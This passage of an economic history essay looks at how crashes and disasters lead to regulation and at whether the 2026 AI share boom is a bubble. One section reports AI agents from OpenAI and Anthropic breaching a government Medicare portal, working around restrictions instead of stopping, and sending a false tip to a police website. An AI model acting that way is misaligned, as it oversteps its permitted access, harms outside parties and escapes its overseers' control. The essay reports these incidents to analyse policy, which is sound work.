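A cause for one day's price move is easy to find after the fact. Commentators used the same election to explain a rise of 1.6% on Wednesday and a fall of 4.4% on Thursday. If prices had risen on Thursday too, they could have pointed to that day's good figures on unemployment claims and productivity. If noteworthy political news arrives on half of all trading days, half of all crashes will coincide with such news by chance.

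An event study makes this harder by asking whether a share moved more than usual, given what the market did:

abnormal return = actual return − beta × market return

Suppose Vertiv has a beta of 1.5, AMD has a beta of 2, and each stock typically moves by 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the market. When the S&P 500 rose by 1.6% on the Wednesday, Vertiv should have gained 2.4%. It lost 13%, so its abnormal return was −15.4%, about five times its typical movement. On the Thursday, AMD should have lost 8.8%. It lost 17.3%, so its abnormal return was −8.5%, less than three times its typical movement. With these invented but reasonable betas, the day the market rose provides better evidence of a political effect than the day of the crash.

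The method cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together, such as an election result that investors are still reacting to and weak earnings from chip designers. Studying several days at once captures slow reactions but also more unrelated news. In 2026, AI companies also make up so much of the S&P 500 that subtracting the market's return removes part of any effect on AI stocks.

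Comparing companies that differ in their exposure to a political decision would help show whether it caused investors' losses. If the vote caused the losses, shares in suppliers with many orders in Ohio or Texas should have fallen further than shares in similar suppliers whose customers build abroad.

### From booms to politics and back

The Massachusetts regulator in 1929 was partly reacting to the boom, since it objected to Boston Edison's share price. A high share price implies that investors expect large profits, which customers and officials may regard as overcharging, so a boom can provoke political decisions that hurt it. By contrast, the government had been considering a law like the Electric Lighting Act since 1879, well before the lighting boom, because gas and water companies had used their local monopolies to charge high prices for poor service.

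In 2026 the AI industry's physical expansion provoked much of the opposition to it. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Ballot measures usually have to qualify months before an election, so investors' losses in October are unlikely to have prompted those against data centres. If the vote helped to lower share prices, caution spread from the public to investors.

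That caution may have been about the effects of building data centres rather than the dangers of AI itself. The measures concerned construction and were separate from the AI safety bills before Congress, and State Street's analysts described worries about power demand, infrastructure and the effect on local communities. Someone who votes against a data centre because she expects higher electricity bills may have no opinion on whether AI models are safe.

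## How accidents and crashes lead to stricter rules

A vote can stop a data centre from being built, but rules on a technology's dangers usually need a new law or a regulator willing to enforce an old one. Lawmakers also have many other demands on their time. Political scientists who study why stalled proposals suddenly pass have paid particular attention to disasters. If a fall in share prices can also get a stalled proposal passed, investors' caution could lead to stricter safety rules.

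### Focusing events and policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon described three streams of policymaking: problems that people have noticed, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short time in which the three can meet and a stuck proposal can pass, though most windows close before anyone can use them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that the streams can develop in any order. Specialists may need to have a solution ready before anyone asks for it, because attention often moves to another problem before they could design one.

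Suppose in any year there is a one in four chance of a shocking accident, an even chance that a workable proposal for stricter rules exists, and an even chance that the legislature would pass it. If the three are independent, they coincide once in 16 years on average. If specialists always keep a proposal ready, they coincide once in eight years. In reality they are not independent, because an accident can make legislators more willing to act. A market crash might do so too, by making the industry less popular.

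Focusing events are sudden, visible harms that move a neglected problem onto the political agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* studied the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate the debate. Interest groups then compete to widen the issue or contain it. Birkland (2018) argued that Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad, and that other researchers had mostly kept only the part about sudden and unpredictable events.

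By that narrower standard, a share crash is an imperfect focusing event. The internet crash of 2000 was sudden and visible to everyone, but it did not make a particular remedy obvious, the way a failed brake does. The decline of British railway shares took five years, so it was hardly sudden.

Another theory explains why rules can stay the same for decades before an event changes them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the "policy monopolies" identified by political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. These are stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who has access to the decisions. Policy can change when the monopoly breaks down. Railway safety in Victorian Britain was close to such a monopoly, since the companies treated brakes and signals as technical matters for their own managers.

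### The Armagh collision and the railway law of 1889

On June 12, 1889, a Sunday school excursion train with about 940 people aboard stalled on a steep climb outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew divided it so that the engine could take the front carriages to the next station. The driver could brake every carriage while the train was whole, but the brakes on the rear ten vehicles released when the crew disconnected them. A handbrake and stones under the wheels failed to hold these vehicles, which ran about a mile and a half down the hill and hit the next train. The collision killed about 80 people and injured 260.

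An automatic brake instead comes on when the connection breaks. Better signalling would also have helped. The railway spaced its trains by time, so the second train left Armagh after a 20-minute wait even though the line ahead was blocked. Under the block system, no train may enter a section of track until the one in front has left it.

The Board of Trade had recommended both measures for years but could not enforce them. Six days after the collision, the MP Francis Channing reminded the House of Commons that in 1877 the Board had urged the companies to act on automatic brakes. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, for June 18, 1889, 18% of the rolling stock in England still had no continuous brake, and another 22% had one that did not meet the Board's conditions. The company involved at Armagh had known about the problem with its brake since 1878, when an inspector reported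 on a failure of the same kind of brake, as the minister confirmed in an exchange printed in Hansard as *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company*. According to a question in Hansard for July 15, 1889, the company used the block system on 23 of its 518 miles.

The harm was visible and the proposal was already old, but Parliament's willingness to act was in doubt because the government had promised not to introduce any more controversial bills that session. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the President of the Board of Trade, made a bill conditional on the accident inspector's findings. The inspector concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the disaster.

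Besides brakes and signals, Hicks Beach's first bill covered the couplings between goods wagons, which railway workers had to step between the buffers to fasten, and the replacement of dangerous level crossings with bridges. On July 23, according to Hansard, he told MPs that the coupling clauses faced "very large and persistent opposition" and offered to drop them. One member still objected, which delayed the bill. Hicks Beach then withdrew it and introduced a narrower one.

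Hansard for August 2, 1889 shows how little attention the new bill received. A member questioned whether the required 40 MPs were present, and the House stopped the debate to count them and found that they were. The bill passed that stage without a vote against it and became law on August 30, 79 days after the collision. It allowed the Board of Trade to order companies to install automatic brakes, the block system and interlocking, which prevents signals and track switches from being set in conflict.

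The Armagh accident influenced both the content and the timing of the law. Several MPs regretted the loss of the coupling clauses, and one blamed the owners of private wagons. Wagons crushed many workers each year, but usually one at a time, and no single death had the effect that Armagh did. Parliament did not give the Board of Trade broad powers over such dangers to railway workers until 1900.

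The Liberal MP John Brunner argued that passengers would be safer if companies chose their own equipment, because they understood it better than officials did. His worry was reasonable because a law can lock in a design just before someone invents a better one. But he preferred to rely on public opinion, and after twelve years of advice, 40% of English rolling stock was still below the Board's standard. The historian Jack Simmons writes in *The Oxford Companion to British Railway History* that serious accidents caused by inadequate brakes ceased in Britain once the companies had complied.

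### A lineman's death and New York's overhead wires

In New York the law came before the accident. In 1884 the state legislature ordered large cities to bury their electric wires by November 1885. Nobody could meet the deadline, so in 1885 the legislature set up commissioners to arrange underground conduits, and in 1887 it gave their powers to a Board of Electrical Control. According to CUNY's history of the city, businessmen such as Jay Gould, the head of Western Union, won injunctions whenever the city tried to make them bury the wires.

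Several people died from electric shocks in 1888 and 1889. According to NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*, a coroner's report in 1889 called electric wires "a constant danger to life". The board declined to adopt Mayor Hugh Grant's motion to remove badly insulated wires immediately, but on October 9, 1889, it told lighting companies to stop using overhead wires until its expert had certified them as safe. The next day, the New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right* reported that Grant thought no insulation could make the wires safe and that Thomas Edison agreed.

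On October 11 a Western Union lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire above a busy street near City Hall. His body hung burning in the wires while a lunchtime crowd watched. Joseph I. C. Clarke, a newspaperman who saw it, wrote to Edison that the death had focused "the public feeling against the 'live' wires" and would make Edison's views timely. Edison also had a commercial interest, because his company buried its cables and competed with firms whose wires hung overhead. In Birkland's terms, he was a rival trying to widen the issue.

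Grant ordered the removal of badly insulated lighting wires on October 12, and two days later the arc lights went out. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) quotes a newspaper of the time describing "endless tunnels of gloom". The companies obtained an injunction against the removals, but an appeal court overturned it in December. In *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*, the New York Supreme Court rejected the companies' defence that the board had refused them permits for repairs. The judges reasoned that a company that wanted to make its wires safe could have gone to court for a permit, and none had. They ruled that the city could remove a dangerous wire without warning its owner, but could not destroy safe equipment along with it.

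Feeks's death seems to have done less to clear the streets of wires than is usually claimed. The City Record's *Report for the Quarter and Year ending December 31, 1889* gives a total of 2,760 miles of wire removed that year, about 709 of them from October to December. That is about 236 miles a month, compared with 228 a month from January to September. But the injunction delayed some of the work, and much of the earlier wire may have been dead. The effect on lighting was far larger. Of the 1,316 electric street lamps under contract, all but 134 went dark, and the city relit thousands of old gas lamps.

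Feeks's death therefore made officials enforce an existing policy more forcefully and helped them defend it. The public's fear also hurt the industry's finances. *Electric Lighting*, a report that the *Otago Daily Times* reprinted in February 1890, described New York's lighting companies as "practically going out of business" and said that the Brush company had dismissed about 500 workers. Electrical shares had not collapsed before the public became afraid.

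### From the crash of 1929 to the laws of 1933–35

The laws that followed the Wall Street crash took much longer. Congress passed no major securities law while share prices were falling from 1929 to 1932. In 1932 the Senate banking committee began an inquiry, at first mainly into short selling, which President Herbert Hoover blamed for pushing prices down. The inquiry had little effect until the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, in January 1933.

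In February Pecora questioned Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank. Mitchell admitted that he had avoided income tax for 1929 by selling bank shares to his wife at a loss. Other testimony showed that the bank's securities business had sold the public Peruvian bonds despite internal warnings about Peru's credit. Mitchell resigned within days. Franklin Roosevelt became president on March 4, with large Democratic majorities in Congress, and signed the Securities Act on May 27. The act required companies selling new securities to the public to register them and disclose their finances.

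Roosevelt's advisers had precedents for the main idea. Many states already regulated sales of securities, and the drafters borrowed from British company law. A second law, in June 1934, created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to supervise the markets and allowed the Federal Reserve to limit borrowing against shares.

Congress did not pass the law on utility holding companies until August 1935, although work on it had begun before the crash. In 1928 the Senate had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the industry, and the failure of Insull's companies in April 1932 caused a scandal while the investigation was under way. The utilities fought back by flooding Congress with telegrams, but in July 1935 a Senate inquiry led by Hugo Black showed that many were fakes, some signed with names copied from directories. The final law allowed regulators to break up tall pyramids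 of holding companies but did not address the physical dangers of electricity.

### From March 2000 to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress rewrote the rules for company accounts more than two years after internet shares collapsed in the spring of 2000. The SEC had proposed part of the remedy that June, when its chairman, Arthur Levitt, tried to stop accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, because an auditor might overlook bad accounts to keep a profitable client. The large firms and many members of Congress objected, and in November the SEC adopted a weaker rule.

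Enron, an energy-trading company that had used partnerships to hide its debts, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. In April 2002 the House of Representatives passed Michael Oxley's fairly mild accounting bill. A stronger Senate bill by Paul Sarbanes cleared committee on June 18, but its future was uncertain. On June 25 the telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments, inflating its profits.

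The Senate passed the stronger bill by 97 votes to 0 on July 15. President George W. Bush signed the final law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on July 30, five weeks after WorldCom's disclosure. The act created a board to oversee auditors, required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited.

### Falling prices or exposed fraud

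The delays were much shorter when counted from the exposure of wrongdoing or harm than from the peak in prices:

| Law or order | Peak in prices | Visible harm or exposure | Delay after the peak | Delay after the harm or exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway safety law, August 30, 1889 | No preceding crash | Armagh collision, June 12, 1889 | – | 11 weeks |
| New York wire removal order, October 12, 1889 | No preceding crash | Lineman's death, October 11, 1889 | – | 1 day |
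| Securities Act, May 27, 1933 | September 1929 | Mitchell's testimony, February 1933 | 3 years 9 months | 3 months |
| Utility holding company law, August 26, 1935 | September 1929 | Insull's failure, April 1932 | Almost 6 years | 3 years 4 months |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 30, 2002 | March 2000 | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001; WorldCom's disclosure, June 2002 | 2 years 5 months | 8 months; 5 weeks |

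This suggests that exposed fraud, rather than falling prices, was the immediate cause of stricter rules, though which exposure to count from is partly a matter of judgement. Counting from the first Senate hearings of 1932, the Securities Act came more than a year later. The long struggle over utilities also shows that a scandal does not guarantee a quick law when the industry is well organised.

Fraud alone does not seem to have been enough to bring stricter rules. In February 1998 Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, admitted that it had overstated past profits by more than $1 billion. Two months later news of accounting irregularities at Cendant, a travel and property company, wiped out about $14 billion of its market value in a day. Arthur Andersen audited Waste Management and later Enron and WorldCom. But the market was booming, most shareholders were growing richer, and Congress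 did not change the law.

In the years around 2000, major frauds came to light in a rising market, but Congress passed no law in response. Prices then fell for more than a year, and it still passed none. When more frauds came to light in the falling market, Congress acted within months. The comparison is rough because Enron and WorldCom were much larger scandals than the earlier ones, and an election was due in November 2002. The S&P 500 also lost about 18% between June 25 and July 23, 2002, while Congress was debating, so some legislators were probably responding to both the frauds and the falling market.

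Falling prices can also expose wrongdoing. In *The Great Crash, 1929* (1955), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called the amount of undiscovered embezzlement "the bezzle". It grows in good times, when people are trusting and money is plentiful, and shrinks in a slump, when creditors examine the books. Enron's hidden partnerships depended partly on the company's share price and became harder to sustain as it fell. A crash may therefore lead to new laws after a delay, by revealing wrongdoing that went on throughout the boom.

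### Whether caution about money spreads to other hazards

Both crashes led mainly to financial laws. American drug regulation in the 1930s suggests that investors' losses did not make the public less tolerant of danger in general. In June 1933, days after Roosevelt signed the Securities Act, his allies introduced a bill to strengthen the weak food and drug law of 1906. The same Congress that had quickly passed financial reforms let the bill stall. Late in 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent that the manufacturer had not tested for safety, killed more than 100 people. In June 1938, Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe.

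The drug industry had not caused the crash, so it may have escaped the anger directed at banks and utilities. Internet companies after 2000 are a closer test, because regulators wanted to restrain the same industry that had lost investors' money. In May 2000, ten weeks after the Nasdaq's peak, the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law on internet privacy. It had found that only a fifth of randomly sampled websites that collected personal information followed all its basic principles, such as telling visitors how the site would use their data and giving them a choice about it.

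The crash soon gave the FTC an example of the harm. Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' data, but in June 2000 it offered its customer list for sale. The FTC sued the next month. Congress still did not pass a general privacy law. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the agency's support for one, saying that it was too early to know how to write a workable law and that he would put more effort into enforcing existing rules. A Senate committee approved a privacy bill in May 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it.

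Several things had changed besides share prices. Muris took over after the presidential election of 2000, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 turned attention from privacy to security, much as Cairney and Zahariadis would expect. The failure of the privacy proposal therefore does not prove that a crash cannot help such laws, but it shows that a crash in the same industry, a ready proposal and a well-publicised example were not enough. The one lasting change was a narrow one to American bankruptcy law, which since 2005 has provided for an ombudsman to advise the court when a failed company wants to sell personal data in breach of its own privacy policy.

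The Armagh rail disaster supports the same conclusion, because Parliament acted without a financial crash. The disaster happened decades after the railway manias, when railways were an established business. In these cases, lawmakers responded to immediate harm. Losing money in an industry could still make the public more suspicious of it as a whole, but none of these safety laws depended on that.

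### The end of Dalhousie's Railway Board

Enthusiasm can also remove oversight. In August 1844, as railway promotion accelerated, the British government set up a Railway Board under Lord Dalhousie to advise Parliament on proposed lines. *Committee of the Privy Council for trade and plantations 1786-1870* (Sainty, 1974) lists the Inspector General of Railways and senior Board of Trade officials among its members. The Railway Board compared rival schemes for the same district and recommended which to approve. For example, the Board of Trade's report of February 28, 1845 covered competing lines between London, Worcester and Wolverhampton.

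The Railway Board could only advise, and it soon drew criticism. One MP, in Hansard, accused it of discouraging competition and so making the public "the slaves of the railway directors". In the House of Lords, Lord Brougham asked for information about one of its members, Captain O'Brien, and about a W. O'Brien who managed a railway company with schemes before the Board. Dalhousie replied that he could give the date of the captain's appointment but had no control over information about the manager's shares (Hansard, February 17, 1845). The Board's reports led promoters to withdraw only a few of the 224 railway bills awaiting Parliament that session.

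The government abolished the Railway Board that summer, shortly before railway shares peaked. In Hansard's *Railways and the Board of Trade*, the government explained that the Board of Trade's ordinary committee would take over the work. Companies still had to submit their plans. Officials could still warn Parliament about a particular bill, but they would no longer routinely rank rival schemes.

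The boom was probably not the only reason the Railway Board ended. Suspicion of favouritism and the widespread belief in competition could have ended it even in a quieter market. But the boom created many more promoters whom the Board's reports could offend, and many MPs were themselves railway investors. The safety inspections that had begun in 1840 continued, but the end of the Board removed a check on how many lines promoters would build, and overbuilding was later a main cause of shareholders' losses. In 1846, after share prices had begun to fall, Parliament created a new body of Railway Commissioners, which it abolished in 1851.

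### Coffee and Romano on laws made after crashes

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the American legal scholar John Coffee argues that financial regulation regularly tightens after a crash and loosens as memories fade, a pattern he calls a "regulatory sine curve". It arises because investors are numerous and each has little at stake, while the firms they invest through are few and have a lot at stake. Suppose a rule would save ten million investors $10 each, or $100 million in total, and cost 20 firms $4 million each, or $80 million in total. Each firm would still have reason to spend heavily on fighting the rule, while an investor with $10 at stake would have little reason to defend it. A crash makes investors angry enough to push for stricter rules for a while. Once they lose interest, the firms keep lobbying over the details of the rules and the regulator's budget.

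The history of the laws described above partly supports Coffee. In November 1999, four months before the Nasdaq peaked, Congress repealed the main barriers it had put between commercial banks and securities firms in 1933. Sarbanes-Oxley requires auditors to check companies' internal controls, but Congress permanently exempted small companies in 2010 and gave many newly listed companies up to five years' relief in 2012. But the disclosure rules of 1933 and 1934 survived many booms, and Congress did not repeal the utility holding company law until 2005. Rules can last after memories of a crash fade when a permanent agency and a profession of lawyers and accountants develop around them.

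Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks the period when regulation tightens is more dangerous. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she argues that Congress passed the act in a panic, adopting proposals that had circulated for years, and did not examine whether they worked. She found that most earlier studies gave little reason to think companies got worse audits when they bought consulting from their auditors. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), she proposes that laws passed in a crisis expire after a few years unless Congress reviews and renews them.

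Robert Prentice and David Spence replied to Romano in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* (2007) that she had read the research too selectively and that good evidence supported several of the law's main provisions. Coffee objects to automatic expiry because, by the time a law came up for renewal, the public would have stopped paying attention and the industry would only need to block a vote. His objection is strong if memories fade as he describes, but it does not address a rule that was a mistake from the start.

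The Armagh law suggests that a law can be passed quickly and still be well prepared. Parliament took 11 weeks, but inspectors had spent many years recording how accidents happened and which equipment would have prevented them. Romano complains that the proposals in Sarbanes-Oxley were old but not well tested. On this view, the evidence that specialists collect before the chance to legislate arises matters more than how long legislators debate.

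### The AI incidents of 2026

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Most dated from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September, *Information Age* reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

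Anthropic disclosed similar problems on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

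These incidents are weak focusing events by Birkland's standard. The companies revealed them weeks or months later, often several at once, and the known harm was small. Unlike Feeks's death, which a crowd watched, they happened with nobody watching. Officials also had to rely on the companies to find out what had happened, whereas a railway could not have hidden the collision at Armagh.

Officials still responded, most quickly where they already had legal powers. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations. The Commission had gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their developers only on August 2. As in New York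 in 1889, an incident led officials to use a law they already had. The Commission's questions also came before the steepest losses in AI shares in November, so investors' caution can't have prompted them.

Polls suggest that the American public was wary of AI before the 2026 incidents. In a Gallup survey published in 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. The survey cannot show whether the incidents changed opinion, and agreeing with a pollster is easier than giving up a useful product or voting on the issue. The exit poll at the midterm elections came closer to measuring political demand, but it combined AI with data centres.

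After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, Americans became more worried about AI while investors became more enthusiastic about it. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question about the growing use of AI for several years. The percentage who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still about half in 2025. Nvidia's share price more than doubled between the first two of those surveys.

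## How far a turn can be foreseen

On December 5, 1996, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan asked in a speech whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The S&P 500 doubled over the next three and a half years before it crashed. Even at the bottom in October 2002, it was slightly higher than on the day he spoke, so an investor who had sold after the speech could not have bought back at a lower price during the crash. Greenspan had reason to worry about a fall, but his warning did not help investors predict when it would come. Researchers have made much more progress in forecasting whether a fall is likely than in forecasting its timing.

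### Forty run-ups in American industries

Historians of bubbles mostly study booms that crashed. To find out how often booms crash, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, collected every run-up in an American industry between 1928 and 2012. An industry qualified if its shares had returned at least 100% over two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude rebounds from slumps. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from a high point within the two years after the industry qualified.

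They found 40 run-ups, of which 21 crashed. They then repeated the exercise with lower and higher thresholds, and with industries in other countries since the 1980s:

| Gain over two years, both in total and relative to the market | American industries that crashed within two years | Industries in other countries that crashed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% (21 of 40) | 50% (53 of 107) |
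| At least 150% | 80% (12 of 15) | 67% (34 of 51) |
| Usual rate, whatever the past gain | 14% | 24% |

A doubling in price made a crash almost four times as likely as usual in America, but it was much less useful for predicting when the crash would come. In the 21 American crashes, prices peaked on average six months after the doubling, having risen another 30%. If an investor sold at 100 when the price had just doubled, and it then climbed to 130 before falling 40% to 78, she was right to sell, though she would have appeared wrong for half a year. Shares in precious metals rose another 107% in the late 1970s. If she had sold those at 100, a 40% fall from 207 would have left them at 124, still well above her selling price.

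The delay between the signal and the peak also varied by country within a single boom. During the internet boom, the signal appeared in German technology shares in March 1998, 23 months before they peaked, and in Swiss technology shares in the month they peaked.

Someone who acted on every 100% gain in America would have had 19 false alarms out of 40, with no crash within two years. Health-care shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978, then gained more than 65% a year for another three years. Waiting for a 150% gain would have cut the false alarms to 3 out of 15, but it would have given warning of only 12 crashes instead of 21, and given it later.

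Some of these run-ups count as false alarms only because of the two-year limit. British railway shares fell so slowly after 1845 that a similar run-up might be counted as one that never crashed.

### Features that came before crashes

Greenwood, Shleifer and You also asked whether anything besides the size of the gain distinguished the run-ups that crashed. Four features of the industry helped:

- Its share prices had become more volatile over the past year, compared with other industries.
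- More of its companies had recently issued new shares.
- Its newer companies had risen faster than its older ones.
- More of the price rise had come in the second of the two years, which they call acceleration.

High share prices across the whole market, relative to past profits, were another warning sign. Heavy trading was not, because it accompanied both the run-ups that ended in a crash and those that did not. Sales growth was not a warning sign in the American data either. Sales were growing fast in nearly all these industries, so record revenue is weak evidence that a boom will last.

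Forty run-ups are too few to estimate the chance of a crash after a doubling precisely. If they were independent, the true chance could plausibly lie anywhere between about 37% and 68%. But some of them were part of the same boom. Software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment each count once in the late 1990s, though all four belonged to the internet boom. Cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities each count once in the late 1920s. If the 40 run-ups amounted to only 15 separate booms, the range would widen to about 27% to 78%.

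Testing eleven features on a small number of cases can make some appear to matter by chance. Greenwood and colleagues corrected for this and still found six that distinguished the crashes. The foreign data mostly show the same pattern, but they come largely from after 1996 and so include many of the same booms.

In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) extended the industry tests to 2024 and applied them to records from 1871 to 1938. They replicated the earlier findings but concluded that booms do not reliably predict crashes. In their view, booms predict volatility, which makes both large gains and large losses more likely. By contrast, Greenwood, Shleifer and You had found that only 18% of industries went on to another large gain after doubling, and that this chance did not rise with the size of the run-up. The disagreement matters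 more to someone betting on a fall, who could be ruined by a large gain, than to someone preparing for a crash, since a large loss becomes more likely on either view.

Chip makers came close to this kind of run-up in 2026. By July 10, the seven largest American technology companies had trailed the S&P 500 by more than 7% for the year and an index of chip shares by nearly 80%, according to State Street (2026). Chip shares had therefore beaten the broad market by roughly 70 percentage points in little more than six months, a strong case of acceleration. They had fallen 20% by the November election, half the drop that would count as a crash.

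### Fama's objection

The economist Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for his work on asset prices, doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He argues that people call a boom a bubble after it has crashed, and that nobody has found a reliable way to identify one beforehand. If such declines were predictable, shares that had risen a lot should earn unusually low returns afterwards.

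After the 40 American run-ups, the industries returned an average of 7% over the next year and about zero over two years, much the same as the market. These averages are compatible with a high chance of a crash because gains in some industries offset losses in others. Over two years, the 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% and the other 19 gained an average of 46%, for an overall average return of about −0.2%.

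Fama's case is weaker for the largest run-ups. After gains of 150%, American industries returned 28 percentage points less than safe assets over two years, though with only 15 cases the result is barely significant. Features such as rising volatility and new share issues also helped predict returns. An investor who used them could have beaten the market over two years, but hardly ever over one, because the warnings came too early.

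Fama could reply that anyone can find a profitable rule in old data, and that nobody in 1928 knew which features to watch. He also argues that every test for mispricing depends on a theory of what returns investors should require, so apparent mispricing may only mean that the theory is wrong. Greenwood, Shleifer and You concede that crashes alone do not prove irrationality, because investors may sensibly raise their valuations on good news until they are disappointed. This part of the dispute is unlikely to be settled soon, but preparing for a crash does not require settling it, since a 53% chance of losing 40% matters whether or not the price was rational.

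### Credit booms and financial crises

Forecasters predict financial crises better when they combine share prices with debt. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It counts a crisis when bank shares fell by more than 30% and many banks failed, or when depositors and other short-term lenders rushed to withdraw their money. A country was in the "red zone" for business lending if its growth in business debt over the previous three years was in the top fifth of all cases and its rise in share prices was in the top third.

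When a country was in the red zone, a crisis followed within one year 13% of the time and within three years 45% of the time, compared with about 7% within three years in normal times. A steady risk of 13% a year would produce only a 34% chance over three years, so the risk grew after the first year. A similar red zone for household debt and house prices was followed by a crisis within three years 37% of the time. The United States was in that zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis came in 2007.

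These signals give false alarms and also miss crises. More than half of the red zones for business lending passed without a crisis in the next three years, and 36% of crises came when the country had not been in either zone during the previous three years. Stricter thresholds would reduce the false alarms but miss more crises. Danielsson and colleagues' finding that long calm periods precede banking crises may help predict some of the missed ones, but it doesn't predict their timing any better.

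The AI boom probably meets the share-price half of the test, which requires a rise of about 30% after inflation. The S&P 500 rose by more than 50% in the three years to December 2026. The debt half is harder to meet, because business debt would have to grow by about 9 percentage points of GDP in three years. In the American economy, that is roughly $2.8 trillion on top of the increase needed to keep pace with GDP growth. Wachter and Wachter put the total for the five largest AI spenders at about $2.5 trillion from 2024 to 2027, and the largest companies have paid for much of their share out of profits. Unless companies borrow for much more of the spending, AI shares could therefore crash without the conditions that usually come before a banking crisis.

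### Statistical tests for an AI bubble

Another line of research looks for bubbles in the pattern of prices. The usual tests fit an equation of the form

price now = constant + δ × previous price + random change

If δ is 1, the price wanders, and a rise does not tend to lead to further rises. If δ is above 1, the price tends to rise faster the higher it already is, and statisticians call the series explosive. The most widely used test estimates δ over many overlapping periods to find when explosive growth began and ended.

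Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom*, applied that test to prices from January 2017 to January 2025. They found bubbles from December 2022 onwards in the Nasdaq and in all of the seven largest American technology companies except Apple. In *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), they again found clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

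Two studies from 2026 dispute the standard test for bubbles, for different reasons. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that profits from a successful technology can grow explosively for a while, and that sensible prices then do the same. In its simulations of markets with a new technology but no bubble, the test gave false alarms 93% of the time, although it was set to give them 5% of the time.

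To correct for this, they estimated how the Nasdaq had followed productivity, patents and investment in information technology between 2006 and 2019. They used that relationship to predict the index from 2020 to 2025, then tested the gap between the actual and predicted levels for explosive growth and found none. On average the index was about 17% lower than predicted.

This correction can hide a bubble, because a bubble can raise the investment that is supposed to justify it. Chen and colleagues estimate that 10% more investment in information technology goes with an index about 23% higher. If overexcited companies buy too many chips, the predicted index rises, and the gap between it and the actual index no longer shows the bubble. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their result limits how much explosive growth remains unexplained but does not prove that there is no speculation.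 Their method also barely detected the internet bubble. It found one from December 1999 to March 2000, but only at a lenient level of significance, and found none when they estimated the relationship over slightly different years.

The second objection is that turbulent prices can look like explosive ones. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, designed a date-stamping test that allows for changing volatility and applied it to daily prices of twelve technology and chip companies. For 2022 to 2026, their test flagged six of the twelve, while an older test that ignores changes in volatility flagged eleven. Their test dated the start of bubbles in Alphabet, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron to September or October 2025, and all three were still under way when the data ended in 2026. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq as a whole.

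Both studies contradict Basele and colleagues on the index. Corrections for technology or volatility cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Chen and colleagues also found no explosive behavior after 2020 when they ran the standard, uncorrected test on Nasdaq prices since 1975. The result evidently depends on how many years of data the test covers.

Sarkar and Wells's results also need careful reading. They flag a company when its score would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so they could expect about one false alarm among twelve companies without bubbles. The date they give for the end of a bubble marks the end of explosive growth, which is easily mistaken for the start of a crash. In their main results, Nvidia's bubble ran from November 2023 to September 2024. Yet its shares were worth $147 in November 2024, eight times their price in January 2023, and the company's value reached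 a new record two years later. An investor who sold in September 2024 because they expected a crash would have sold far too early.

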